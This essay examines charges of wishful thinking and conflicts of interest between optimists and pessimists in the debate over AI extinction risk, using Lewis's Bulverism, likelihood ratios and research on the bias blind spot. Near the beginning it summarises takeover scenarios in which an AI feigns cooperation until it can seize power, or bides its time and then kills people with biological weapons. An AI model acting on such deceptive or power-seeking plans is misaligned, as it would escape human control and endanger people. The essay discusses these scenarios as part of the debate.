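# Assessing accusations of wishful thinking in the debate over AI risk

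## The dispute over AI risk and the charge of wishful thinking

The dispute over AI risk concerns whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or take the future permanently out of human hands, and how likely that is. For years, people debated the question in a few online forums and philosophy departments. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the debate spread to newspapers and legislatures, and each side began accusing the other of believing what it wants to believe. Those who fear the worst often say that the unworried believe what is profitable or comforting. The unworried reply that the fearful have something to sell, or enjoy being the ones who saw the danger coming.

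Optimists here are people who think the chance of an AI catastrophe is small or manageable, and pessimists are people who think it is large enough to demand drastic action. The words refer to these views, not to temperament. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen describes the typical advocate of AI safety as someone who likes technology and enjoys riding in a driverless taxi, while some of the people least worried about extinction detest AI products.

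### What an AI catastrophe would be

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad ways AI might cause such an outcome. People could use very capable systems as weapons, for instance to make a pathogen or cripple infrastructure, or they could lose control of the systems.

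Loss of control is harder to picture. The concern is that companies may build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, before anyone knows how to make it reliably pursue what people want. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects expert statements on how this might happen. They range from a single system that cooperates until it is strong enough to seize power, to AI that gradually replaces people across the economy, politics and social life until they have no control left. "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending of the first kind. Pinker's sceptical retelling in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) has the AI bide its time, deliver cures and prosperity, and then kill almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an impediment.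 Hardly anyone thinks present systems have such powers. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, judged that the systems of its day could not cause a loss of control, so the argument is about future systems.

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The figures range over almost the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put his at 99.99%. Pinker reports that the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", has given figures between one in five and one in three. Scribner lists Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, declines to give a number but calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

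These estimates cover different outcomes. Alexander's figure is for extinction and carries no date. Amodei's is for a catastrophic outcome, and other people count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two people who both say 20% may therefore disagree a good deal, and some of the gap between high and low numbers may come from the definition. There is also no agreed way to calculate the number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that p(doom) sounds scientific without having data behind it, and Hinton himself told CNN that anyone offering such a probability is making a wild guess. The lack of a shared method partly explains why motive comes up so often. Opponents look for something else that might have produced a number, and they can easily point to a wish or a salary, although a different definition or a different hunch about technology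 could explain it equally well.

### The groups in late 2026

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices rather than the two camps that press accounts often describe. At least six groups matter for judging accusations about motive, and some people belong to more than one.

Campaigners for a halt want governments to stop or pause the development of the most advanced AI systems. Their best-known theorist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In November 2026, hundreds of people joined a march in London called by Pause AI UK, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. Opponents describe the movement as well financed. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes the street-level groups as badly short of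 money, though it is itself an appeal for funds. Both descriptions could be true of different parts of the movement. The campaigners also have allies from well outside the movement. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The psychology of a small circle of theorists does not easily explain why an actors' union would endorse it.

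A second group of pessimists is made up of researchers outside the companies. Hinton, formerly of Google, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the warnings in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The physicist Max Tegmark organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. The group is still growing. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recounts that Jacob Tsimerman announced, right after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers, also a mathematician, agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried he should be.

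Some company leaders warn of the danger and build the technology anyway. Amodei left OpenAI because he felt that it took the risks too lightly, and co-founded Anthropic, now one of its main rivals. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) notes that critics call this hypocrisy. Amodei rejects the accusation that he wants to control the industry, and Fortune (2025) reported that he objected angrily to being called a "doomer". According to Justen, some pessimists regard Anthropic as one more company racing towards disaster, while others see a cautious developer whose place at the frontier lets it do the necessary research and raise the alarm.

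The fullest statement of the view that change will be manageable is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. LeCun reaches a low estimate of the risk for a different reason. He thinks that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, lack real understanding of the world and will not lead to human-level intelligence.

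Critics concerned with present harms form a separate tradition, which grew out of research on bias in facial recognition and criminal sentencing. Its leading figures include Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Meredith Whittaker. These critics argue that speculation about extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already hurts. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes the related point that the likelier losses are much more mundane, and remarks that the latest warnings arrived just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Most of these critics count as optimists about extinction risk. They are also hostile to the industry, so the idea that low estimates come from people with money in AI poorly explains their views.

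Finally, opponents of regulation want development to go faster. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser; and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips the AI boom depends on. They accuse the pessimists of fronting for companies that want rules to crush smaller rivals. eNCA observes that members of this group make their fortunes from the technology's success, and that Andreessen and his allies fund political campaigning that Anthropic is now trying to match.

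### How dangerous, and how soon

The words "optimist" and "pessimist" describe how dangerous a person thinks AI is, but they don't indicate when that person expects powerful AI to arrive. Estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability are called timelines, and a person's timeline does not determine their p(doom).

The doctrines that Amadori and colleagues distinguish show this separation. Some experts believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower every rival. Others believe that superintelligence will escape everyone's control and end in extinction or subjugation. Both groups tend to expect it soon, but they disagree about whether its makers can control it. A looser group expects slower progress and an AI that takes over many human tasks without ending civilisation, and its members range from optimistic to pessimistic about the effects on society.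 Kapoor and colleagues map views along different axes, with a similarly odd result. Many AI chief executives share a corner of the map with some of the industry's fiercest critics, since both expect superintelligence to get past the institutions that would normally slow it down.

A motive may therefore bias a person's view of how soon powerful AI will come but not of how dangerous it will be, or the reverse. In Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs* (2026), LeCun advises against listening to chief executives because they have a "vested interest" in talking up the power of their products. That is a reason to discount their claims about what AI can do, and perhaps about how soon it will do more. To explain a high p(doom), the accuser needs separate evidence for a further claim, such as that fear works as advertising or brings in rules that help the companies. By contrast, someone who longs for a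 cure for a sick relative has a reason to hope both that powerful AI comes soon and that it is safe.

In 1998, as Justen recounts, Yudkowsky declared that reaching superintelligence as fast as possible was the provisional meaning of life. He later reversed his view of what the outcome would be, but he still thought such machines were possible and momentous.

### The basic terms

Six terms recur in accusations about motive, and the purchase of a house illustrates all of them.

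Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence partly according to what one wants to conclude. For example, a buyer who has fallen for a house accepts a surveyor's clean report at once but pays for a second opinion on a bad one. Wishful thinking is motivated reasoning in which a person rates an outcome as more likely because he wants it, as when the buyer decides that the old roof will last another twenty years because he cannot afford a new one. Defined this way, the term suits accusations against optimists better than accusations against pessimists, since almost nobody wants extinction. Critics usually allege instead that pessimists want something the belief brings with it, such as importance, funding or the company of people who share it.

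People can also protect a comfortable view by avoiding the evidence. Gowers admits that part of him resisted reading about extinction risk because he feared the duties that might follow. He compares this with never opening Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that its readers become vegetarians. He says his avoidance of the subject left him with the kind of objections that make better-informed people roll their eyes. Such an admission is stronger evidence of wishful thinking than an opponent's guess, but this one applies only to Gowers.

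A conflict of interest is a stake, such as pay, shares or standing, that gives a person reason to prefer one conclusion. An estate agent who earns a commission on a sale may still be right about the roof. Justen discloses such a stake, as his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Readers can use the disclosure to decide where to check his account more carefully, but it does not show that the account is mistaken.

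Psychologizing is explaining an opponent's view by motive or character instead of answering the argument for it. For example, a house buyer's sister says the roof sags, and he replies that she has always been jealous instead of checking the roof. Explaining where a belief came from can also leave the argument for it unanswered. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi open the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* by tracing today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s. That history may be accurate, but it doesn't settle whether superintelligence is dangerous.

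A base rate is how common something is in the relevant population, before anyone examines the particular case. For a house buyer, it is the share of roofs the same age as the one he is considering that fail within ten years, and he should find it out before he inspects the tiles. If most people with money at stake have slightly biased judgement, a slight bias in one executive does not distinguish her from the others. A selection effect is a pattern produced by who enters, stays in or speaks for a group, and it can arise without any distortion in anyone's beliefs. The neighbours on a street may all praise it because the people who hated it have moved away. Similarly, a safety team may consist almost wholly of worried people because worried people applied.

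### Lying, bias and error

Accusers often shift between three different charges: lying, sincere bias and plain error. A liar says what he does not believe. A sincerely biased person believes what he says, but partly because of his wishes or interests. A person in plain error has reasoned badly or lacked a fact, and would have been wrong even with nothing at stake.

While still at Meta, LeCun made nearly the whole range of accusations in a single exchange about Amodei. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports him saying that a man who warns of doom and keeps building must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or that Amodei might instead have a superiority complex. He added that Amodei was in any case "deluded" about the dangers and power of current systems. But someone who is deluded about a danger is sincere in warning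 of it, so the charge of delusion undercuts the charge of dishonesty if both concern the same warnings. LeCun also leaves out the reasoning that many at Anthropic would give for their own work, which is that the technology is dangerous but others will build it regardless, so it is better to take part. That reasoning may be wrong or self-serving, but acting on it does not make someone's warnings dishonest.

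Accusations of lying, sincere bias and error require different evidence. To show that a speaker is lying, an accuser needs signs that his private belief differs from his public one, such as internal messages or personal decisions that make no sense if he means what he says. Sincere bias produces no such signs, so the accuser has to show that judgement varies with the stake, either because people in the same position lean the same way or because one person applies a stricter standard to unwelcome evidence. An accuser can show error from the argument alone.

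The same distinction limits what a rebuttal achieves. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op", an accusation of organised deceit (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*). A journalist on a programme carried by OPB replied that Coxon had left the company and so did not necessarily have anything to gain from regulation. The reply weakens the idea that he spoke for money, but he could still be sincerely biased, mistaken or right.

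Readers can easily read too much into a small error. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk, criticising the figure, restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years sooner than his words would usually mean. She may have taken "decade" to mean the 2020s, though a suspicious reader might say that the shorter deadline makes the claim easier to dismiss.

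### The order of the checks

The first check is the accusation's wording, because an accusation that no observation could count against can be rejected without examining the evidence. The later checks rule out rival explanations. What a bias would prove is relevant only once there is some reason to believe the bias exists.

1. State the accusation exactly: whom it covers, whether it concerns danger or timelines, whether it alleges lying or sincere bias, and what would count against it.
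2. Gather the evidence for it, and ask whether evidence of the same kind would convict the accuser's own side.
3. Compare it with the base rate, meaning how far wishes and interests bend the judgement of people in general.
4. Look for selection effects in who joins each camp, who answers surveys and who gets heard.
5. Ask whether ordinary disagreement would produce the same difference of opinion, because honest people can start from different assumptions and read the same evidence differently.
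6. Turn to forecasts that have come due, and see whether the errors run in the direction that the alleged motive predicts.
7. If a bias survives all this, work out what it changes. It may be a reason to give less weight to a person's word, while any argument that the person has offered still needs an answer.

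## Stating an accusation so that evidence can count against it

Suppose a critic says that AI executives play down the danger because their wealth depends on it, and someone names an executive who has warned of extinction. The critic can keep his belief by replying that he meant the other executives, or that the warning is a form of advertising. He can do this because his accusation never ruled anything out. To make it testable, he has to specify which executives he means and what counts as playing down the danger before he looks at the evidence.

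### What the accuser has to name

The accuser should identify the group he means by something other than its opinions. "Doomers with a saviour complex" does not meet this standard if he decides who has the complex by looking at who is worried. He should also name one specific motive, such as the value of a person's shares, because "interests" can cover almost anything. Finally, he must say which belief the motive distorts and in which direction, since a wish that shortens someone's timeline may not change their p(doom).

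The mechanism is how the motive leads to the belief. A person might demand more proof for unwelcome arguments, avoid reading them, or mix only with people who agree. Each habit leaves different evidence. For instance, someone who avoids the other side's writing will usually be bad at stating its best arguments, which anyone can check by asking him to state them.

The accuser should also estimate how large the effect is and what the person would believe without the motive. A stake that moves an estimate from 5% to 4% is a real bias, but too small to worry about. A person can have a motive that makes no difference to their estimate. For example, LeCun's doubts about large language models would probably lead him to a low estimate of the risk whoever paid his salary.

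The table rewrites one vague charge against each side in this form. The percentages are only illustrations, and either charge may be false.

| | Against optimists | Against pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Vague charge | "AI researchers call it safe because that's where the money is." | "Doomers believe in doom because it makes them feel important." |
| Who | Researchers at the largest AI companies who own company shares | Staff of AI safety organisations with five or more years in the field |
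| Motive | The value of the shares | Standing among colleagues who share the belief |
| Belief and direction | p(doom), pushed down | p(doom), pushed up |
| Mechanism | They search harder for flaws in arguments for danger than in arguments for safety | They search harder for flaws in arguments for safety than in arguments for danger |
| Size | Halves the typical estimate | Doubles the typical estimate |
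| Belief without the motive | 10% instead of 5% | 10% instead of 20% |
| What would count against it | Similar researchers without shares give the same estimates | Staff gave equally high estimates before they joined |

Neither comparison would settle the matter alone. Researchers without shares may have turned down the companies' offers because they were already worried, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the effect of owning shares. If safety staff were just as worried before they joined, the charge that their standing biases them fails, and a selection effect (worried people choosing safety work) better explains their high estimates.

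### The reversal test

An accuser can fill in most of these details and still have a worthless explanation if he could have explained the opposite belief the same way. If the head of an AI company announces that her product might kill everyone, a critic can say that fear makes the product sound powerful and invites rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Had she announced that it was safe, the same critic could have said that reassurance keeps regulators away and customers buying. The desire for profit fits both announcements, so her making one of them is no evidence that this desire produced it. Explanations based on temperament often have the same defect, because anxious people exaggerate some dangers and refuse to look at others.

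The reversal test involves replacing a belief with its opposite and seeing whether the story about motives works equally well. If it does, it explains neither belief. In *Bulverism* (1944), the writer C. S. Lewis applied an early version of the test to his own religion, Christianity. Critics told him that the comfortable parson had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in the next world. Lewis agreed, but replied that modern people have every reason to convince themselves that no eternal penalties stand behind the morality they are rejecting. Both motives may be real, but neither shows whether Christianity is true.

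An accuser can sometimes repair an explanation that fails. Perhaps a company that sells itself as the careful one profits from fear, while a company that sells chips to everybody profits from calm. That is possible, but the accuser then has to say in advance which firms belong in which group, and he is wrong if their statements don't fit those groups.

A similar check is to apply the same motive to a different subject. The wish to be the one who saw disaster coming would explain warnings about nuclear war equally well, and nuclear weapons are dangerous. So we can't conclude from the wish alone that a warning about AI is exaggerated. An accusation that fails either check is unsupported, though the person accused may still be biased.

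### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that the belief is true or false. If the house buyer's jealous sister shows him a photograph of the sagging roof, her jealousy doesn't change the roof's condition. Whether an argument is sound depends on whether its premises are true and support the conclusion. People arguing about AI also often make the opposite mistake. They find a flaw in an argument for catastrophe and conclude that AI is safe, although a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

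Lewis illustrates the point with a bank balance. Suppose he has done his accounts and believes that he has a large sum at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check the figures. His wishes are relevant only if the figures are wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake. Lewis called the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining the error "Bulverism". He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his mother say "Oh you say that because you are a man" in reply to his father's claim about triangles.

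Lewis also poses a dilemma for people who routinely make such accusations. If wishes taint every thought, they taint the accusation too. If they taint only some thoughts, the accuser needs a way to tell which. A thought's agreement with the thinker's wishes doesn't show that it is tainted, because some things people want to be true are true.

The bank example, however, is easier to settle than the dispute over AI, because anyone with the accounts can redo the sum, but there is no agreed way to calculate p(doom). A lender who could not see the accounts would sensibly want to know whether Lewis always overestimated his balance. Lewis is right that knowing this cannot settle what is in the bank, but it can change how much the lender should rely on his word.

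Once someone has heard a speaker's argument, the speaker's reliability should matter much less. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) explains why with the example of a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise that to 90%. The hour then gives no further information, or is "screened off", because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

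Yudkowsky sees the same structure in expertise. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because of those arguments. Someone who knows the arguments in full therefore learns almost nothing more from the fact that an expert accepts them:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The expert's motives stop mattering in the same way if the hearer has the whole argument and can follow it. Yudkowsky concedes that these conditions never hold perfectly, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence and judging a single step may take thirty years of experience. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely give their full technical case to an audience that can understand it, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky accepted this,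 but thought that people still rely too much on authority when they could partly judge the arguments themselves.

Hanson's objection leaves more room for motive than the equation suggests, because a motive can affect which arguments a person presents. A company could publish ten true points in favour of safety and leave out five against it, and a reader who checked all ten would find no error. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, mentions a courtroom parallel. A wise juror knows that a lawyer has looked for experts who favour her side, and may discount what they say even if each of them is impartial. In a public dispute, the speaker's opponents will usually be glad to supply the missing points.

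### Readers who cannot check the argument

Most people who follow the dispute over AI cannot test its technical parts, so they have to find some way to weigh the speakers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, divides what experts say into esoteric statements, which outsiders cannot check, and exoteric ones, which they may be able to check. The claim that a training method gives an AI stable goals is esoteric, while the claim that companies are racing to release new models is exoteric. Goldman thinks esoteric statements make up much of any expert's case, and outsiders are also badly placed to judge how strongly those statements support the conclusion.

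Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that such a person can use instead: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials and appraisals they have, what their interests and biases are, and how often they have been right before. Even an outsider may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never manages to reply. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, but a fallible one, because a practised debater can look well informed. In 2024 a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put the point more harshly, saying that popular cranks often beat experts in debate before audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments.

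The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives similar advice to people who must act on expert claims. It holds that non-experts can only rely on everyday social judgement about whom to believe. The questions it lists include one about interests and biases and one about track records.

So Lewis's rule is not enough, because someone who cannot check an argument has good reason to ask about the person making it. In the dispute over AI, nearly every expert has a stake, whether in shares, grants or reputation. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, considers cases where all the available experts may be biased or have interests that differ from the public's, and suggests that this is the usual situation. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points to evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. An outsider will probably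 never find an unbiased expert, so it is more useful to work out how much weight a biased expert's word still deserves.

### How much a motive takes off a speaker's word

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a speaker would say something if it were true, divided by the probability that they would say it if it were false. A hearer should multiply their prior odds that the statement is true by this ratio to get their new odds.

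Suppose a hearer thinks AI is as likely to be safe as not, so his odds are 1 to 1. A well-informed speaker with little at stake would say "safe" 90% of the time if AI is safe and 30% of the time if it is not. When this speaker says "safe", the hearer should multiply his odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3. His odds become 3 to 1, which is a 75% probability that AI is safe.

Now suppose that the speaker has a strong motive to reassure people. He would say "safe" 95% of the time if AI is safe and 80% of the time if it is not. The ratio falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and the hearer ends up 54% confident that AI is safe. Most of the fall comes from the rise from 30% to 80%. The hearer now learns little from the speaker's word, because the speaker would say "safe" almost as often if AI were unsafe.

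The hearer still ends slightly above 50%. If the speaker would say "safe" whether or not it was true, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the hearer's estimate would not change. A reassurance is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when AI is dangerous than when it is safe. That does happen, for instance with a factory that issues safety statements only after a leak, but the speaker's salary does not establish it. It is therefore a mistake to infer that AI is dangerous because someone profits from calling it safe, or that AI is safe because a campaigner's standing depends on the danger. If the campaigner would say "dangerous" 95% of the time if AI is dangerous and 80% of the time if it is not, his warning raises the probability of danger from 50% to 54%.

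Nobody has measured these percentages for anyone in the AI debate, and it would take experiments to find out how far motives distort judgement in practice. But the arithmetic shows that the accuser needs to estimate how often the speaker would make the same claim if it were false, which is harder to find out than how much the speaker earns.

Weak testimony can add up. If ten speakers with the strong motive all said "safe", and each had judged the matter independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 5.6 and raise the hearer's confidence from 50% to 85%. But independence is a strong assumption. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a hearer knows the guru's opinion, each follower's agreement has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. The same caution applies to executives who repeat an industry line and to campaigners who took their estimate from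 one admired theorist.

### Statements against interest

We can see from the same figures why people give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. The speaker with a strong motive to reassure says "safe" 95% of the time if AI is safe, so he says "dangerous" only 5% of the time. If AI is not safe, he says "dangerous" 20% of the time. His warning is therefore four times as likely if AI is not safe, and it moves a hearer from even odds to 80% confidence that AI is dangerous. That is a shift of thirty percentage points, compared with four for his reassurance.

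A reluctant witness's warning is stronger evidence than a neutral witness's only if his reluctance reduces false alarms by a larger factor than it reduces true warnings. The neutral witness says "dangerous" 10% of the time if AI is safe and 70% of the time if it is not. His warning is 7 times as likely if AI is dangerous, so it raises a hearer's probability of danger from 50% to about 88%. If the reluctant witness would give a false alarm just 1% of the time and a true warning 20% of the time, his warning would be 20 times as likely if AI is dangerous, and it would raise the hearer's probability from 50% to about 95%.

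The hearer also has to identify the speaker's interest correctly. A salesman may admit a small fault in a car so that the customer trusts him about the engine. An employee who gives up valuable shares to issue a warning clearly loses money, but people dispute whether an AI company loses or gains by warning about its own product. A pessimistic safety researcher who publicly lowers his p(doom) may lose standing with colleagues and donors. His change of mind deserves extra weight for the same reason that an executive's warning does when it costs her money.

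### Judging bias in other people and in oneself

All of this assumes that the hearer can tell how biased a speaker is. Ballantyne argues that people can tell this much less often than they think. By a biased person, he means someone who tends to form inaccurate or unreasonable views on some question, but who may still be right on a given occasion. He examines four ways people conclude that an opponent is biased.

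One way to argue that an opponent is biased is to reason that I am right, that he is as able and well informed as I am, and that only bias can therefore explain his mistake. Ballantyne rejects this because it would let anyone dismiss everyone who disagrees with them. Another way is to point out that the opponent has seen compelling evidence and still resists it. That works against members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the earth from space, but it is of little use in the dispute over AI, where neither side has evidence that compelling.

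An accuser can also point to something known to distort judgement. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you are sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel, and the man beside you is just as sure of the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can fairly discount his opinion without assuming that your own is correct. But suppose the father is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne calls this an "enlightening" factor, one that counteracts the bias, and he argues that accusers must look for such factors and seldom do. Examples might include an AI researcher's record of publishing results that hurt the company they hold shares in, or a safety campaigner's record of forecasts that other people have scored.

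The last way is to reason that one of us must be biased and I am not, so you must be. Research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias much more readily in others than in oneself, makes this hard to defend. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), found that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. A replication with 969 participants, *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), found a gap of about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. In one of its experiments, after researchers told 621 people that people commonly rate themselves above average, 82% still maintained that their own ratings were accurate or too modest.

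Ballantyne traces the blind spot to three causes. People judge others by their behaviour but themselves by looking inward, where a biased judgement feels no different from a sound one. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so a well-informed person who disagrees must have something wrong with him. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who supported it did. Finally, people like to think well of themselves. Ballantyne compares the blind spot to flying a small aircraft at high altitude, where lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's reasoning without her noticing. A pilot who suspects this needs an oxygen detector, because going over her fuel calculation again will not help.

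Ballantyne concludes that people should hold their contested opinions with less confidence, because they often have no right to explain away those who disagree. The blind spot is a stronger objection to the claim "I am not biased" than to an accusation based on a documented stake, since a person may see other people's biases quite accurately while missing his own. Ballantyne's case against that kind of accusation relies on other findings, such as that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are. He allows that some cases are easy, including Aksel's father and climate scientists whom the oil industry pays. An AI executive with a fortune in shares looks much like Aksel's father, and so does a researcher whose whole career depends on the danger being real. An accuser who notices only one of them is probably missing a bias of his own.

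Trying harder to be fair does not reliably correct bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first judgement, but Ballantyne cites a warning that people who do this at length often end up more convinced that they were right. He has more hope for something like recusal, as when a journal editor steps aside from a decision in which she has a stake. Someone who accuses AI researchers or safety campaigners of bias could do something similar by letting a person from the other side choose the comparison group before either of them has seen the answers.

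## The case that people who see little risk believe what suits them

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made an early version of this charge in 1950. In a paper on whether machines could think, he listed the objections he expected, including one he called "heads in the sand", which holds that thinking machines would have such dreadful consequences that we should hope and believe they are impossible. Turing thought that people seldom said this so openly, but that most who considered the question felt it. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably necessarily so, because then they cannot lose their commanding position. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more than others do. He did not think the objection needed refuting and suggested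 consolation instead.

Turing offered little evidence, but one of his contemporaries came close to providing some. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, complained in 1949 that comparing thought to machinery encouraged harmful political dogmas and weakened religious beliefs that supported good conduct. These objections to the idea's effects have no bearing on whether it is true. But Jefferson also argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied at length that by the same standard nobody could know that another person thinks. Jefferson plainly disliked the idea of thinking machines, but he also had a reason for rejecting it that deserved an answer.

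Turing's charge was aimed at people who deny that machines can think. Anyone who believes this has no reason to worry about machines taking control, which Turing himself expected to happen at some stage. Most accusers today are talking about people who accept that AI is powerful but still think the danger is manageable. They attribute five motives to these optimists: money and careers at AI companies, the wish to believe their work is good, the wish to avoid dread, attachment to human uniqueness or to a threatened profession, and hope for cures, wealth or a longer life.

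### What each kind of evidence can show

Accusers rely on four kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confession | A person believes that a wish affected their own judgement | Whether they remember correctly, and whether anyone else did the same |
| Incentive | A person has a reason to prefer one conclusion | Whether that reason changed what they believe |
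| Timing of a change of mind | Whether a belief came before or after the stake that supposedly caused it | Whether new evidence arrived at the same time, and whether the stake later hardened the belief |
| Quality of argument | A person accepts reasoning that they would reject on another subject | Whether bias, haste or ignorance explains the lapse, and whether a better argument exists |

Incentives are the easiest evidence to find, since anyone can guess that an AI researcher is well paid, but they are weak evidence on their own because so many people on both sides have them.

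### Pay, shares and careers

Money can affect what people believe without anyone lying. A researcher who concluded that her company's work might kill everyone would have to consider giving up her colleagues, an absorbing job and perhaps shares that could make her rich. She can avoid that decision by finding the arguments for danger a little weak. Kulveit, a researcher who has written about how people might gradually lose power to AI, guessed that when people stake their careers, fortunes and status on making human labour worthless, "their minds will work really hard to not see the choice" about humanity's future.

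Yoshua Bengio made a related case to the companies' own staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), which addressed researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to join an effort that may be pushing humanity closer to catastrophe. He argued that safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected two common justifications for carrying on: that the United States must develop the technology before China, and that each company is the only one that would use it morally. But he granted that staff have real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has.

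Bengio's letter is better evidence of how people at the companies behave than of what they believe. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who keep their heads down even though they see a decent chance that everything spirals out of control. These colleagues haven't talked themselves into a low estimate of the risk, though money may still influence whether they leave. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a similar gap between belief and conduct. Benton thinks humanity may not survive the arrival of superintelligence, and he says competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. A company could therefore act recklessly even if everyone in it judged the danger correctly.

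Benton had already left when he wrote, but some who stayed have also said the risk is high. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key members of Anthropic's staff publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. In *Import AI 431*, Jack Clark (2025), one of the company's founders, compares AI to a pile of clothes on a chair that seems to move in the dark, and says he is sure that it is coming to life. He calls himself a "technology optimist", meaning that he expects very powerful AI to be possible and perhaps near, and says he came to that position uneasily.

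These statements refute the simple claim that working for an AI company makes people call AI safe, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might have said 30% as a university professor, and the fact that 10% is already frightening doesn't show otherwise. The statements also come from people who chose to speak, most of them at one company that presents itself as unusually careful.

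Money explains even less about optimists outside the industry, such as the academics Narayanan and Kapoor and the critics of AI's present harms. They may have reputations to protect, but that is a separate accusation and needs its own evidence. Anyone who makes it would also have to apply it equally to pessimists who have spent years warning of disaster.

Bengio has a stake as well. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invites people to join such work. He reports that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. A reader who discounts an executive's reassurances because she owns shares should also give some weight to Bengio's recruiting.

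### The wish to think one's life's work good

Even a scientist with no financial stake in AI may find it very hard to accept that their life's work endangers everyone. Bengio describes his own difficulty in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He says that for most of a career that began in 1986, he was simply trying to understand the principles of intelligence. He later read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book, which warns about losing control of machines more capable than people. Bengio understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for him and his career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

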